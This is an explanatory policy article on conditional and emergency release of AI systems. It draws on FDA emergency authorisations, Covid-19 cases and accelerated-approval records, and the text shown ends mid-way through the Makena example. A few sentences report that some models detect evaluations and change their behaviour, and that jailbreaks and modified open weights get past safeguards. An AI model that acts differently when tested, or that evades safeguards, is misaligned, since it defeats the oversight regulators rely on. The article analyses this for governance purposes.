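# Conditional and emergency release of AI systems with required monitoring after deployment

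## What is a conditional or emergency release?

A conditional or emergency release is permission to put a product into use before the usual evidence of its safety is complete. The best-known cases come from medicine. A drug regulator may let doctors prescribe a cancer drug while the decisive trial is still running, or let clinics give a new vaccine during an epidemic based on a few months of data, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did for Covid-19 under its emergency use authorisation. In return, the maker must monitor and report what happens, and it can lose the permission. The same idea now comes up for AI. In June 2026 the US government forced the developer Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline, later let it return, and set off an argument over who may set terms for such models.

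Provisional release is the general term for conditional release and emergency authorisation. A conditional release depends on the holder's promise to supply the missing evidence and keep to stated limits. An emergency authorisation is granted to meet a need, usually one that a government has declared, and ends when the need or the justification ends.

### The four parts

Every provisional release has a lower initial standard of evidence, limits on who may use the system and for what, a duty to monitor and report, and a rule for how the permission ends. Lantern, an invented example, is an AI system that reads a patient's chest X-ray and notes and advises an emergency department whether the patient needs a bed. Its developer has tried it on 50,000 old records from three hospitals, and it flagged most of the patients who later got worse. Nobody has yet run a trial to test whether patients do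 better when staff follow its advice.

The entry standard has to be understood in contrast to the ordinary rule. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A new drug normally goes through trials for basic toxicity, then for safety and efficacy in patients, before the regulator decides. Under a provisional release, the regulator can still refuse the product, but some of the testing happens after launch. For Lantern, that means accepting the old records now and the trial later. There must still be a minimum standard for release, so someone must be able to say which result on the old records would have prevented Lantern's release.

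The limits on use should follow from what the evidence supports. For example, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that evidence that a system drafts good messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely advise patients on its own. Lantern's records might support using it as a second opinion, but they are far from enough to support a version that sends people home by itself. The paper also warns that a restriction may have little effect if it exists only in technical documentation. Lantern would have to require a doctor's confirmation on screen before anyone could act on its advice.

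Monitoring after release means comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for risks that the analysis missed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of data for this: how customers have integrated and used a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what impacts and incidents follow. These data differ from confirmatory evidence, which comes from the study that the holder still has to complete. Suppose Lantern's hospitals log every error for two years and find that it missed forty patients. They still would not know how many patients the staff would have missed without Lantern. They would need a comparison group to find out, and the trial that the developer postponed would provide one.

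The permission can become a full approval, lapse on an expiry date or be withdrawn. An expiry date requires the holder to make the case for renewal, whereas without one the regulator has to make the case against a product that people already use. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), a paper on AI in health care, proposes "sunset" clauses for systems that keep changing and that nobody has found a way to monitor. Such systems would get a short licence and then have to be revalidated. In that proposal the expiry date replaces monitoring, but a provisional release needs both, because the data collected during the permission should inform the decision at its end.

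Ordinary approval also involves some follow-up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's system for AI medical devices as three routes to authorisation, backed by a database of adverse events and a power to recall products. It concludes that monitoring is weaker than review before sale because so much depends on manufacturers reporting on themselves. A provisional release therefore relies less on review and more on the weaker safeguard, monitoring. That risk is justified only if the monitoring improves or the need is great enough.

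### Five ways to release the same system

The table sends Lantern out by five routes. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Evidence at entry | Who may use it, and for what | Monitoring and reporting | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | A completed trial in patients | Any hospital, for the approved purpose | Routine reports of adverse events | No end date; the regulator can recall it |
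| Conditional release | The old records, with the trial under way | Twenty hospitals; a doctor confirms each decision | Monthly error reports, then the trial results | Lapses after two years unless the trial supports full approval |
| Emergency authorisation | The old records, weighed against the harm of having nothing better | Patients with the epidemic disease, in overwhelmed hospitals | Rapid reports of missed cases | When the emergency ends, or sooner if the evidence turns |
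| Regulatory sandbox | A test plan that the regulator accepts | Two hospitals, with patients who consent | The regulator follows the test closely | After six months, with no right to sell |
| Developer's own staged release | Whatever satisfies the developer | Partner clinics, then paying customers, then everyone | Whatever the developer chooses to log | When the developer decides |

Conditional release and emergency authorisation can look identical on the first day, but they lapse for different reasons. The conditional permission lapses if the developer never delivers the trial, even if hospitals still want Lantern, whereas the emergency permission lapses if the epidemic ends, even if Lantern worked well. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules, and its main benefit is what the regulator and the firm both learn from it.

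A staged release may be as careful as the others and could include every term of the conditional release, even the monthly reports. But nobody outside the company can hold it to those terms, and it may drop them as soon as a competitor launches. "Staged" can also refer to degrees of openness. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a sequence that starts with research papers, moves to access through an online interface, and ends with the model itself, free to download.

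Real schemes mix these routes. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA has suggested that generative AI devices might pass initial tests, then real-world testing that could go as far as a "shadow deployment" in a working clinic, with monitoring after authorisation. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 also mixed routes. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* that the company widened access in steps at the US government's request, and that its chief executive told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

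### What changes with a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Unlike Lantern, which has one task, a frontier model has no fixed list of tasks, so each of the four parts is harder to write down. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrows the definition to models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

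Whether a release can be fully provisional depends mainly on how users get access to the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can check who they are, keep logs and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocable access for all of the most capable systems. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters. After that nobody can contain the model, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes, and others can modify it to get round its built-in safeguards. A regulator could attach an expiry date to an open-weight release, but downloaded copies would keep working. A release can therefore be fully provisional only with hosted access. Even then, similar capabilities may soon be available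 without these controls, because open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared them.

The evidence available when a model is released comes mostly from pre-release evaluation: tests of what the model can do, and red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. These tests leave gaps. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the next edition of the same report. More testing of the same sort before release may not close that gap.

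Developers fill some of the gap with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they may add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it judges dangerous. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to a summary of the 2026 safety report on the blog barnoldlaw (2026). This is already close to a conditional release in which the developer sets the conditions. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* cited in 2025, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block is called a jailbreak. If permission to release a model depends on its safeguards, a new jailbreak can suddenly remove the grounds for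 that permission, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Where approval is the rule and where release is free

Permission to release a product early is meaningful only if the product normally needs permission to be released. Whether an AI system needs it varies greatly with the kind of product.

In the United States, the FDA must authorise a medical system such as Lantern before release. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about chest pain usually needs no such authorisation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) contrasts AI with "every other safety-critical technology", which needs certification, and objects that AI can enter hospitals on little more than the vendor's word. This objection is too strong for medical devices but roughly accurate for general-purpose models in most places.

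The exceptions are partial. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk uses to be assessed against standards before deployment, which Carpenter and Ezell class as an entry barrier distinct from approval regulation. China is the clearest case of required government approval, if the James Madison Institute is right that a registration process there turned into a government veto over which AI products citizens can use. The institute presents this as a warning to Washington, so its account may be slanted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control capacity" in only five. That indicator combines several abilities and does not count the countries that require approval, but it suggests that few governments are ready to run an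 approval process.

In the United States, it is unclear whether developers need government approval to release a model. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Yet after the action against Fable 5 and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, critics concluded that approval was required in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls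 it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework. Developers therefore cannot look up the standard their models must meet, so they cannot know whether a given release is early, late or ordinary.

Regulators must also decide what should need approval. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation, thinks FDA-style approval fits specific applications best, since a regulator can check whether a system like Lantern works at its one task. Nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying general model in advance. Carpenter and Ezell add that users and other firms modify models after release, and it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product that needs its own approval.

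### Why the same scheme draws opposite objections

Whether a conditional permit loosens or tightens control over an AI system depends on what would happen without it. A one-year permit with limits on use and monthly reports would loosen control over Lantern, which would otherwise wait for its trial, but the same permit would tighten control over a frontier model that its developer could otherwise have launched immediately.

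People who dislike regulatory delay tend to favour the permit in medicine. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the FDA to refrain from enforcing its rules on some health AI, provided companies are more open with the agency. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Those figures show that American patients have fewer products, but they don't measure whether patients are worse off as a result.

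Defenders of premarket approval object to early release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have strong reasons to comply with the law because they cannot enter the market without approval. It also argues that a legal scholar's point about drugs may hold for AI, namely that we knew little about how they worked until an agency made firms find out. If that is right, early release has a drawback even when the product turns out to be safe, because a company that is already selling Lantern has less reason to finish the trial.

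Where developers can already release models without permission, supporters and opponents of conditional release switch sides. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against a senior White House adviser's suggestion that models should be released only once "proven safe". Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay notes that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models often come and go within 10 to 15 months. It adds that large firms cope with paperwork better than small ones, and that requiring approval for systems that generate speech may violate the US constitution. A provisional permit would partly answer the complaint about delay, since its purpose is to shorten the wait. It would not address the constitutional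 objection, and a firm that needs no permission today would still be worse off.

Anderljung and colleagues see deployment with safeguards as a middle option between unrestricted release and none, with a new risk assessment when significant new information emerges. Others accept government oversight of releases but object to how it is carried out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but condemns the action against Fable 5 as arbitrary because it had no formal testing or agreed threshold behind it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would judge any review by whether it has published thresholds and fixed timelines.

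The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Under such a law, a developer could still release a model without asking permission. The government's restriction, rather than the release, would be provisional, and it would need evidence and an end date.

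## How does emergency authorisation work in medicine, and what did Covid-19 show?

The FDA's power to authorise medical products in an emergency comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created this power with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind, but it also covers natural outbreaks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA used it for drugs, vaccines, tests, ventilators and a few AI systems. Some of those decisions held up well, but at least one went badly.

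### From declaration to authorisation

The procedure starts with the emergency, before anyone reviews a product. Section 564, printed in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, gives four possible grounds for starting it. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that the country faces a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The Secretary of Defense can determine that US forces face such a risk. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can find a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans abroad. The last ground is an official finding that a particular agent poses a "material threat". A significant potential for an emergency is enough, so the FDA can authorise a product before anyone falls ill.

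The HHS secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorisations for a type of product. For Covid-19, the determination came on 4 February 2020. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists four declarations based on it: tests on the same day, respirators on 2 March, other medical devices on 24 March, and drugs and biological products, which include vaccines, on 27 March.

Only then does the FDA consider individual products. It must conclude that:

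- the agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the evidence available, that the product "may be effective" against that disease;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

An approved alternative may count as unavailable if there isn't enough of it to meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, it comes only as a tablet and the patients can't swallow pills.

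Emergency authorisation differs from ordinary approval mainly in its standard for effectiveness, which is that a product "may be effective". To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which usually means randomised trials. The emergency standard "provides for a lower level of evidence", according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), its guidance to manufacturers. The agency will consider animal studies, laboratory work on cells, case reports and uncontrolled trials, weighing them case by case. It can act within hours or days if it has already reviewed the data. The law sets no minimum number of patients or size of benefit. Under this standard, the FDA in 2020 authorised both a drug backed by a survey of 20 patients and a vaccine backed by a trial of more than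 40,000 people.

### Conditions, and how an authorisation ends

For an unapproved product, the FDA must ensure, as far as practicable, that clinicians and patients know its main benefits and risks and how much about them remains unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. The FDA must set terms for reporting adverse events and for access to the manufacturer's records. It may also restrict who distributes or administers the product, and it may require data on safety and effectiveness.

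These duties have two gaps. If the product is already approved for another disease, the FDA can choose whether to require adverse-event reporting. Section 564 also does not require anyone to run a confirmatory trial, whereas accelerated approval, a separate route for drugs, pairs early entry with further study. Use under an emergency authorisation does not count as a clinical investigation. So a product can reach millions of people without anyone learning whether it works, unless somebody runs a trial at the same time.

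An authorisation lasts until the HHS secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes it. The FDA must review each authorisation periodically, and after a year it must tell the sponsor in writing what obstacles to approval remain. It may revise or revoke an authorisation if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health or safety otherwise requires it. When an authorisation ends, a patient already taking an unapproved product may continue if the doctor finds it necessary. The U.S. Code commits all these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves the courts little room to review them.

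Emergency authorisations can last for years. The 2017 guidance calls an authorisation "not a long-term alternative" to approval, yet the FDA still lists among its current authorisations tests for MERS and H7N9 influenza that it first authorised in 2013. The public health emergency for Covid-19 expired on 11 May 2023, but the emergency authorisations stayed in force because they rest on separate declarations. The HHS secretary did not decide until 29 June 2026 that circumstances no longer justified them. Authorisations for Covid-19 devices end on 26 December 2026, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. If the FDA has accepted a device maker's application for ordinary marketing permission before that date, the maker can expect to go on selling while the agency decides. The declaration for drugs and vaccines ends on 29 June 2027,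 more than seven years after it began, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for patients in hospital with Covid-19. It later revoked the authorisation, and a memorandum attached to the revocation letter sets out what it had known when it authorised the drugs (FDA, 2020). The drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory cultures. In a brief report on 100 patients in China, researchers claimed improvement over a control group they did not specify. In a French survey of 20 patients, the amount of virus fell faster in those who took hydroxychloroquine, but the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Doctors knew the side effects well from decades of use, and many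 were already prescribing the drugs for Covid-19.

The FDA limited the authorisation to hospital patients weighing at least 50 kilograms who could not feasibly join a clinical trial. It also told doctors to report every patient's outcome through an online form. By 22 May the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses to state and local health authorities. By 26 May the government had outcome reports for 1,763 patients. The FDA called the reports few, though the true reporting rate is unknown because nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals. Of the patients reported on, 31.7% had died. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug had raised or lowered the death rate, or whether the patients were just very ill to begin with.

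The FDA's general database of adverse events was little better. By 6 May, reviewers had found 385 cases involving the two drugs in the database and the medical literature, but only five mentioned use under the authorisation. There were 109 cases of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal. Reviewers could not work out how common such problems were because they didn't know how many people had taken the drugs. The reports were still useful as a warning, and on 24 April the agency had cautioned against using the drugs outside hospitals or trials.

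RECOVERY, a trial run by Oxford University in British hospitals, tested whether hydroxychloroquine was effective. It randomly assigned 1,542 patients to the drug and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of those given hydroxychloroquine and 23.5% of those given usual care had died. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a useful benefit very unlikely. The investigators stopped that part of the trial on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

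The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorisation quickly for a regulator, but the decision drew mostly on a trial in another country and very little on the required monitoring. The FDA's pharmacologists also re-examined the laboratory studies behind the original authorisation. They concluded that the authorised doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that doses high enough to do so would be toxic. Much of that analysis needed no new patients, so a more careful review in March might have caught the problem. Revocation did not take the drug off the market, because it was already approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

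### Antibody tests

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without an emergency authorisation if they had validated the test themselves, notified the agency and labelled the test with its limits. The agency thought the risk was tolerable because these tests cannot diagnose a current infection and researchers urgently wanted to know how far the virus had spread. Shah and Shuren add in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the policy limited the tests to laboratories with the expertise to judge them.

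Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell tests, and by the end of April 164 had done so, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. Some falsely claimed FDA approval, and others promoted their tests for diagnosis or home use.

The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, checked antibody tests for the FDA against a panel of frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without, and found that a worrying number performed badly. In early May, the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation, seven weeks after allowing the tests to be sold without it, and published minimum standards of accuracy. By then it had authorised 12 tests individually, and more than 200 others were under review or in preliminary talks.

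The clean-up took much longer. By 1 February 2021 the agency had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the officials in charge of devices and diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed" in an editorial excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They wrote that in hindsight they would not have allowed any antibody test onto the market without review, even within the limits they had set. They also wanted government laboratories to be ready to evaluate tests before the next outbreak.

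Those limits were sensible in principle, but they depended on companies describing their own products honestly. The FDA had no independent results to check the companies' claims against until the tests were already on sale.

### Two months of follow-up for vaccines

The FDA was stricter with vaccines, partly because healthy people would receive them. In its October 2020 guidance, the agency asked for large randomised trials with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. It chose two months because harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within about six weeks, and because it wanted to see whether protection outlasted the initial immune response. It had already asked, in earlier guidance, for a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. For a full licence, the FDA expected at least six months of safety follow-up.

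Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy results on 9 November 2020 but waited for the safety data before applying on 20 November. The FDA authorised their vaccine on 11 December. In the main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had caught Covid-19, so the evidence of short-term benefit was already very strong when the vaccine was authorised. Nobody yet knew how long protection would last or whether the vaccine had rare side effects.

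Monitoring after authorisation picked up reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men after their second dose. The FDA added a warning on 25 June 2021, a little over six months after authorisation. It granted full approval on 23 August 2021, by which time about 12,000 vaccine recipients in the trial had at least six months of follow-up. The vaccine decision was easier to defend than the one on hydroxychloroquine because the FDA had stated the minimum evidence it required, so Pfizer knew what it had to produce and outsiders could check whether it had.

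### A clotting disorder that the trial could not show

The FDA authorised the Johnson and Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021, with safety data from 43,783 people followed for a median of eight weeks. Half of them had received the vaccine. On 13 April, 45 days after authorisation, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. Among more than 6.8 million doses, the agencies had received six reports of blood clots in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count, a dangerous combination. All six patients were women between 18 and 48.

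The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to tell doctors how to recognise the disorder, because heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for patients who had it. They lifted the pause on 23 April, after confirming 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and added a warning. On 5 May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then it had confirmed 60 cases, or about 3.2 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 1 June 2023 at the company's request.

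At a rate of 3.2 cases per million, a trial with about 22,000 vaccinated people should produce 0.07 cases. The trial had seen one, in a 25-year-old man, but nobody could tell from one patient whether the vaccine was responsible. Finding out required data from far more vaccinated people. Longer follow-up would not have helped much, because the disorder usually appeared within a couple of weeks of the injection.

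The monitoring worked here for reasons that did not apply to hydroxychloroquine. Doctors already had a national system for reporting vaccine reactions, and the CDC knew roughly how many doses clinics had given. The disorder was also so unusual that six cases stood out, and European regulators had just linked a similar one to AstraZeneca's vaccine, so American doctors knew what to look for. If a vaccine had caused a few hundred extra heart attacks among older people, in whom they are common, the harm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

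### AI devices under the same law

The FDA also authorised devices based on machine learning. In May 2020 it authorised CLEWICU, software that uses intensive care patients' data to warn staff which adults with Covid-19 are likely to develop respiratory failure or dangerously unstable circulation. The evidence for it came from the records of earlier patients rather than from a trial in which some doctors used it and others did not. Hospital staff were allowed to use the software as an aid, but not to treat its warnings as diagnoses. In early 2021 its maker obtained ordinary FDA clearance for the predictions of unstable circulation.

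On 19 March 2021, the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband with light sensors that measure blood flow for a few minutes. A machine-learning model checks the readings for patterns that often accompany infection, such as signs of abnormal clotting. In a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, the device flagged 98.6% of the 69 with confirmed infections and cleared 94.5% of the others. A study in schools gave similar results. The FDA allowed trained staff to use the device only after a temperature check had found no fever, and did not allow its use for diagnosis.

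That last restriction matters because most alarms can be false when few people are infected. Suppose a school screens 1,000 people, of whom ten are infected. At the study's rates, the armband flags all or nearly all of the ten, but also about 54 of the other 990, so roughly five of every six alarms are false. Shah and Shuren gave the same warning about antibody tests in places with few infections. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends someone for a proper test, but it does much more if the school treats it as a diagnosis.

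The armband's authorisation can last no longer than the declaration for devices, which ends on 26 December 2026. The armband may already be less accurate than it was in the study, because its model was trained on the blood flow of people infected in 2020, before most Americans had received a vaccine and before the later variants spread. Section 564 lets the FDA require new data in such a case. But the FDA judged both devices on the quality of their predictions, and neither authorisation rested on evidence that patients did better when staff had the prediction.

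### Does a general-purpose model have the same supports?

Every authorisation covered a known product for a stated disease. A device maker also needs the FDA's agreement to some changes and a new authorisation for others. An AI developer could meet part of this standard by freezing one version of a model, along with its safety classifiers, and reporting any change. Meeting the requirement for a stated use would be much harder. A hospital could seek permission for a model to draft discharge letters, and the FDA could judge that roughly as it judged CLEWICU. But authorising a general assistant would be more like authorising a drug for any disease its buyers thought it might treat.

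The reporting systems were also in place before the pandemic, and they relied on clinicians who could examine patients and recognise something odd, and who had strong reasons to report it. With a general-purpose model, the person harmed may never learn that AI played a part. In a cyberattack, the attacker knows most about the model's role. A developer that provides hosted access to its model can count every request, which is a large advantage over the FDA, which never learned how many patients had taken hydroxychloroquine. But the developer's logs cover only the conversation and rarely show what the user did next.

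AI developers can compare outcomes more easily for common harms than for rare and severe ones. RECOVERY needed thousands of patients and agreement among dozens of hospitals on who would receive which drug. A developer can easily split millions of users into two groups, so it might learn about common harms, such as bad medical advice, more quickly than a drug company could. Doctors noticed the clotting disorder because they had some idea how seldom it occurs without a vaccine, but there is no comparable background rate for attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Nobody would accept a trial that waited for some of those attempts to succeed.

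The regulator's own resources may be the easiest to copy for AI. The FDA could demand records, revoke permission and send test kits to the National Cancer Institute. Governments have set up institutes that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but these depend largely on developers agreeing to give them access, and the US framework for early access is also voluntary. The lesson Shuren and Stenzel drew from the antibody tests applies directly to AI. The laboratory has to exist before the products arrive, because building it afterwards took the FDA weeks, during which poor tests were on sale.

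Section 564 would also be awkward to transfer to AI because it requires that there be no adequate alternative and relies heavily on consent. Last year's model is nearly always an adequate alternative to a new general-purpose model, except perhaps for a specific urgent job such as finding software flaws before attackers do. A patient offered an emergency drug reads a fact sheet, is told what is unknown and can refuse, but a model can harm people who never agreed to its use, such as patients in a hospital whose computers are attacked with it.

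## Do conditional approvals deliver the evidence they promise?

Under a conditional approval, unlike an emergency authorisation, the maker promises to finish the research once the product is on sale. The United States, the European Union and Japan have all run such schemes for more than a decade, long enough to check whether makers keep the promise. Most do, but often late, and regulators have found it hard to act when the results were bad.

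### Three schemes and their defaults

The FDA's accelerated approval began in 1992 and covers drugs for serious diseases. Ordinarily a company must show that a drug helps patients live longer, function better or feel better. Under accelerated approval it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for those outcomes, if the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely", according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department (HHS OIG). The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The approval has no expiry date, so if the trial fails or never finishes, the drug stays on sale until the FDA withdraws the approval or the company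 gives it up.

The EU has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006, and *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* counts 89 by the end of 2023. A medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and its maker must be likely to supply full data in good time. Each authorisation lasts one year, but the maker can renew it repeatedly, and regulators reassess the medicine each time.

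Japan's scheme, introduced in 2014, was designed for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from a patient's own cells. For conditional approval, the maker has to show that the product is safe and can reasonably be expected to work. This approval can last up to seven years, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*. To keep selling the product after that, the maker must apply for full approval with new data.

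Suppose the developer of Lantern, the invented hospital system, reaches the end of the approval term without a trial result. Under the American rules, Lantern would stay in use, and the regulator would have to justify removing it. Under the European rules, the developer would ask for another year, and the regulator could refuse. Under the Japanese rules, the developer would have to withdraw Lantern unless it won an extension.

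### How much of the evidence arrives

The most useful count of late trials is in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023), which identified 177 follow-up trials that the FDA had required for approvals between January 2012 and July 2021 and compared each with its agreed deadline. The FDA had allowed a median of three and a half years. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Companies had since met half of the late requirements, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24 trials were still unfinished, and were a median of 1.8 years overdue. Among cancer drugs, 46% of the trials were late, compared with 15 of the 16 for other diseases.

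HHS OIG's 2022 audit, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 of the 278 applications approved between 1992 and 2021 had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. This figure understates how often trials run late, because it excludes trials that finished late and the 104 include applications whose trials were not yet due. Four applications had trials more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

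A finished trial may also fail to show a benefit. A study published in JAMA in 2024 followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years each. In 26 of them (57%), confirmatory trials had not shown a clinical benefit, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit*. At least nine therefore gained regular approval without a demonstrated benefit. This can happen because some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists this among the main criticisms of the scheme. Some of the trials were still running, so the 57% is not a failure rate. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 15% of the approvals still had trials running after a median of 6.3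 years, and that 22% had been withdrawn.

Withdrawal rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the drugs were good or that nobody was removing the bad ones. The 2022 audit found that 13% of all accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal. For cancer treatments approved from 2009 to 2022, the figure was 23% (15 of 65), according to Flatiron Health's *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (2023). Half of the withdrawals in the audit had come since January 2021, nearly three decades after the pathway opened, which suggests that companies and the FDA had previously left some weak drugs on the market. The JAMA study found that withdrawals have become quicker, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017.

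European regulators can refuse to renew a conditional authorisation each year, but they seldom do. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those years. By March 2025, 14 were still conditional, ten had full authorisation and two had left the scheme. The median time to a final outcome was about four and a half years. One of the two, the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin, left after a recommendation not to renew its authorisation, so the annual review can lead to a medicine leaving the scheme.

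The drugs were approved on limited evidence. Of 28 main studies, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured effectiveness in about 100 patients. Rucaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, shrank tumours in 55% of patients, but a later trial found no survival advantage over chemotherapy. However, a drug can remain conditional without being in doubt. The required study of trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug, was due in March 2022. Three years later the drug was still conditional, even though European treatment guidelines now recommend it at their highest grade.

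An older comparison of cancer drugs, *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, also gives little reason to think that annual renewal makes companies meet their deadlines. By December 2018, companies had met all their obligations to provide clinical data for half of the European approvals that carried them, but they had met them all on time for only one approval. The other half were all behind schedule. In the United States, companies had met every obligation on time for five of 17 approvals and late for eight. The American record looks better than it was because in five cases the FDA released a company from an obligation, which then counted as met on time. The samples were small and included some ordinary approvals.

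### Makena

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a drug can stay on sale after its confirmatory trial has failed. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous premature birth. In the main trial, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to test whether their babies were healthier, and it did not show that they were. The FDA accepted the timing of birth as a stand-in for the babies' health.

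The FDA at first told the company to run more trials. In the second round of review, several reviewers still opposed approval because they doubted that a confirmatory trial was feasible. In the third round, the statistical reviewer agreed to leave most of the remaining concerns to a trial after approval.

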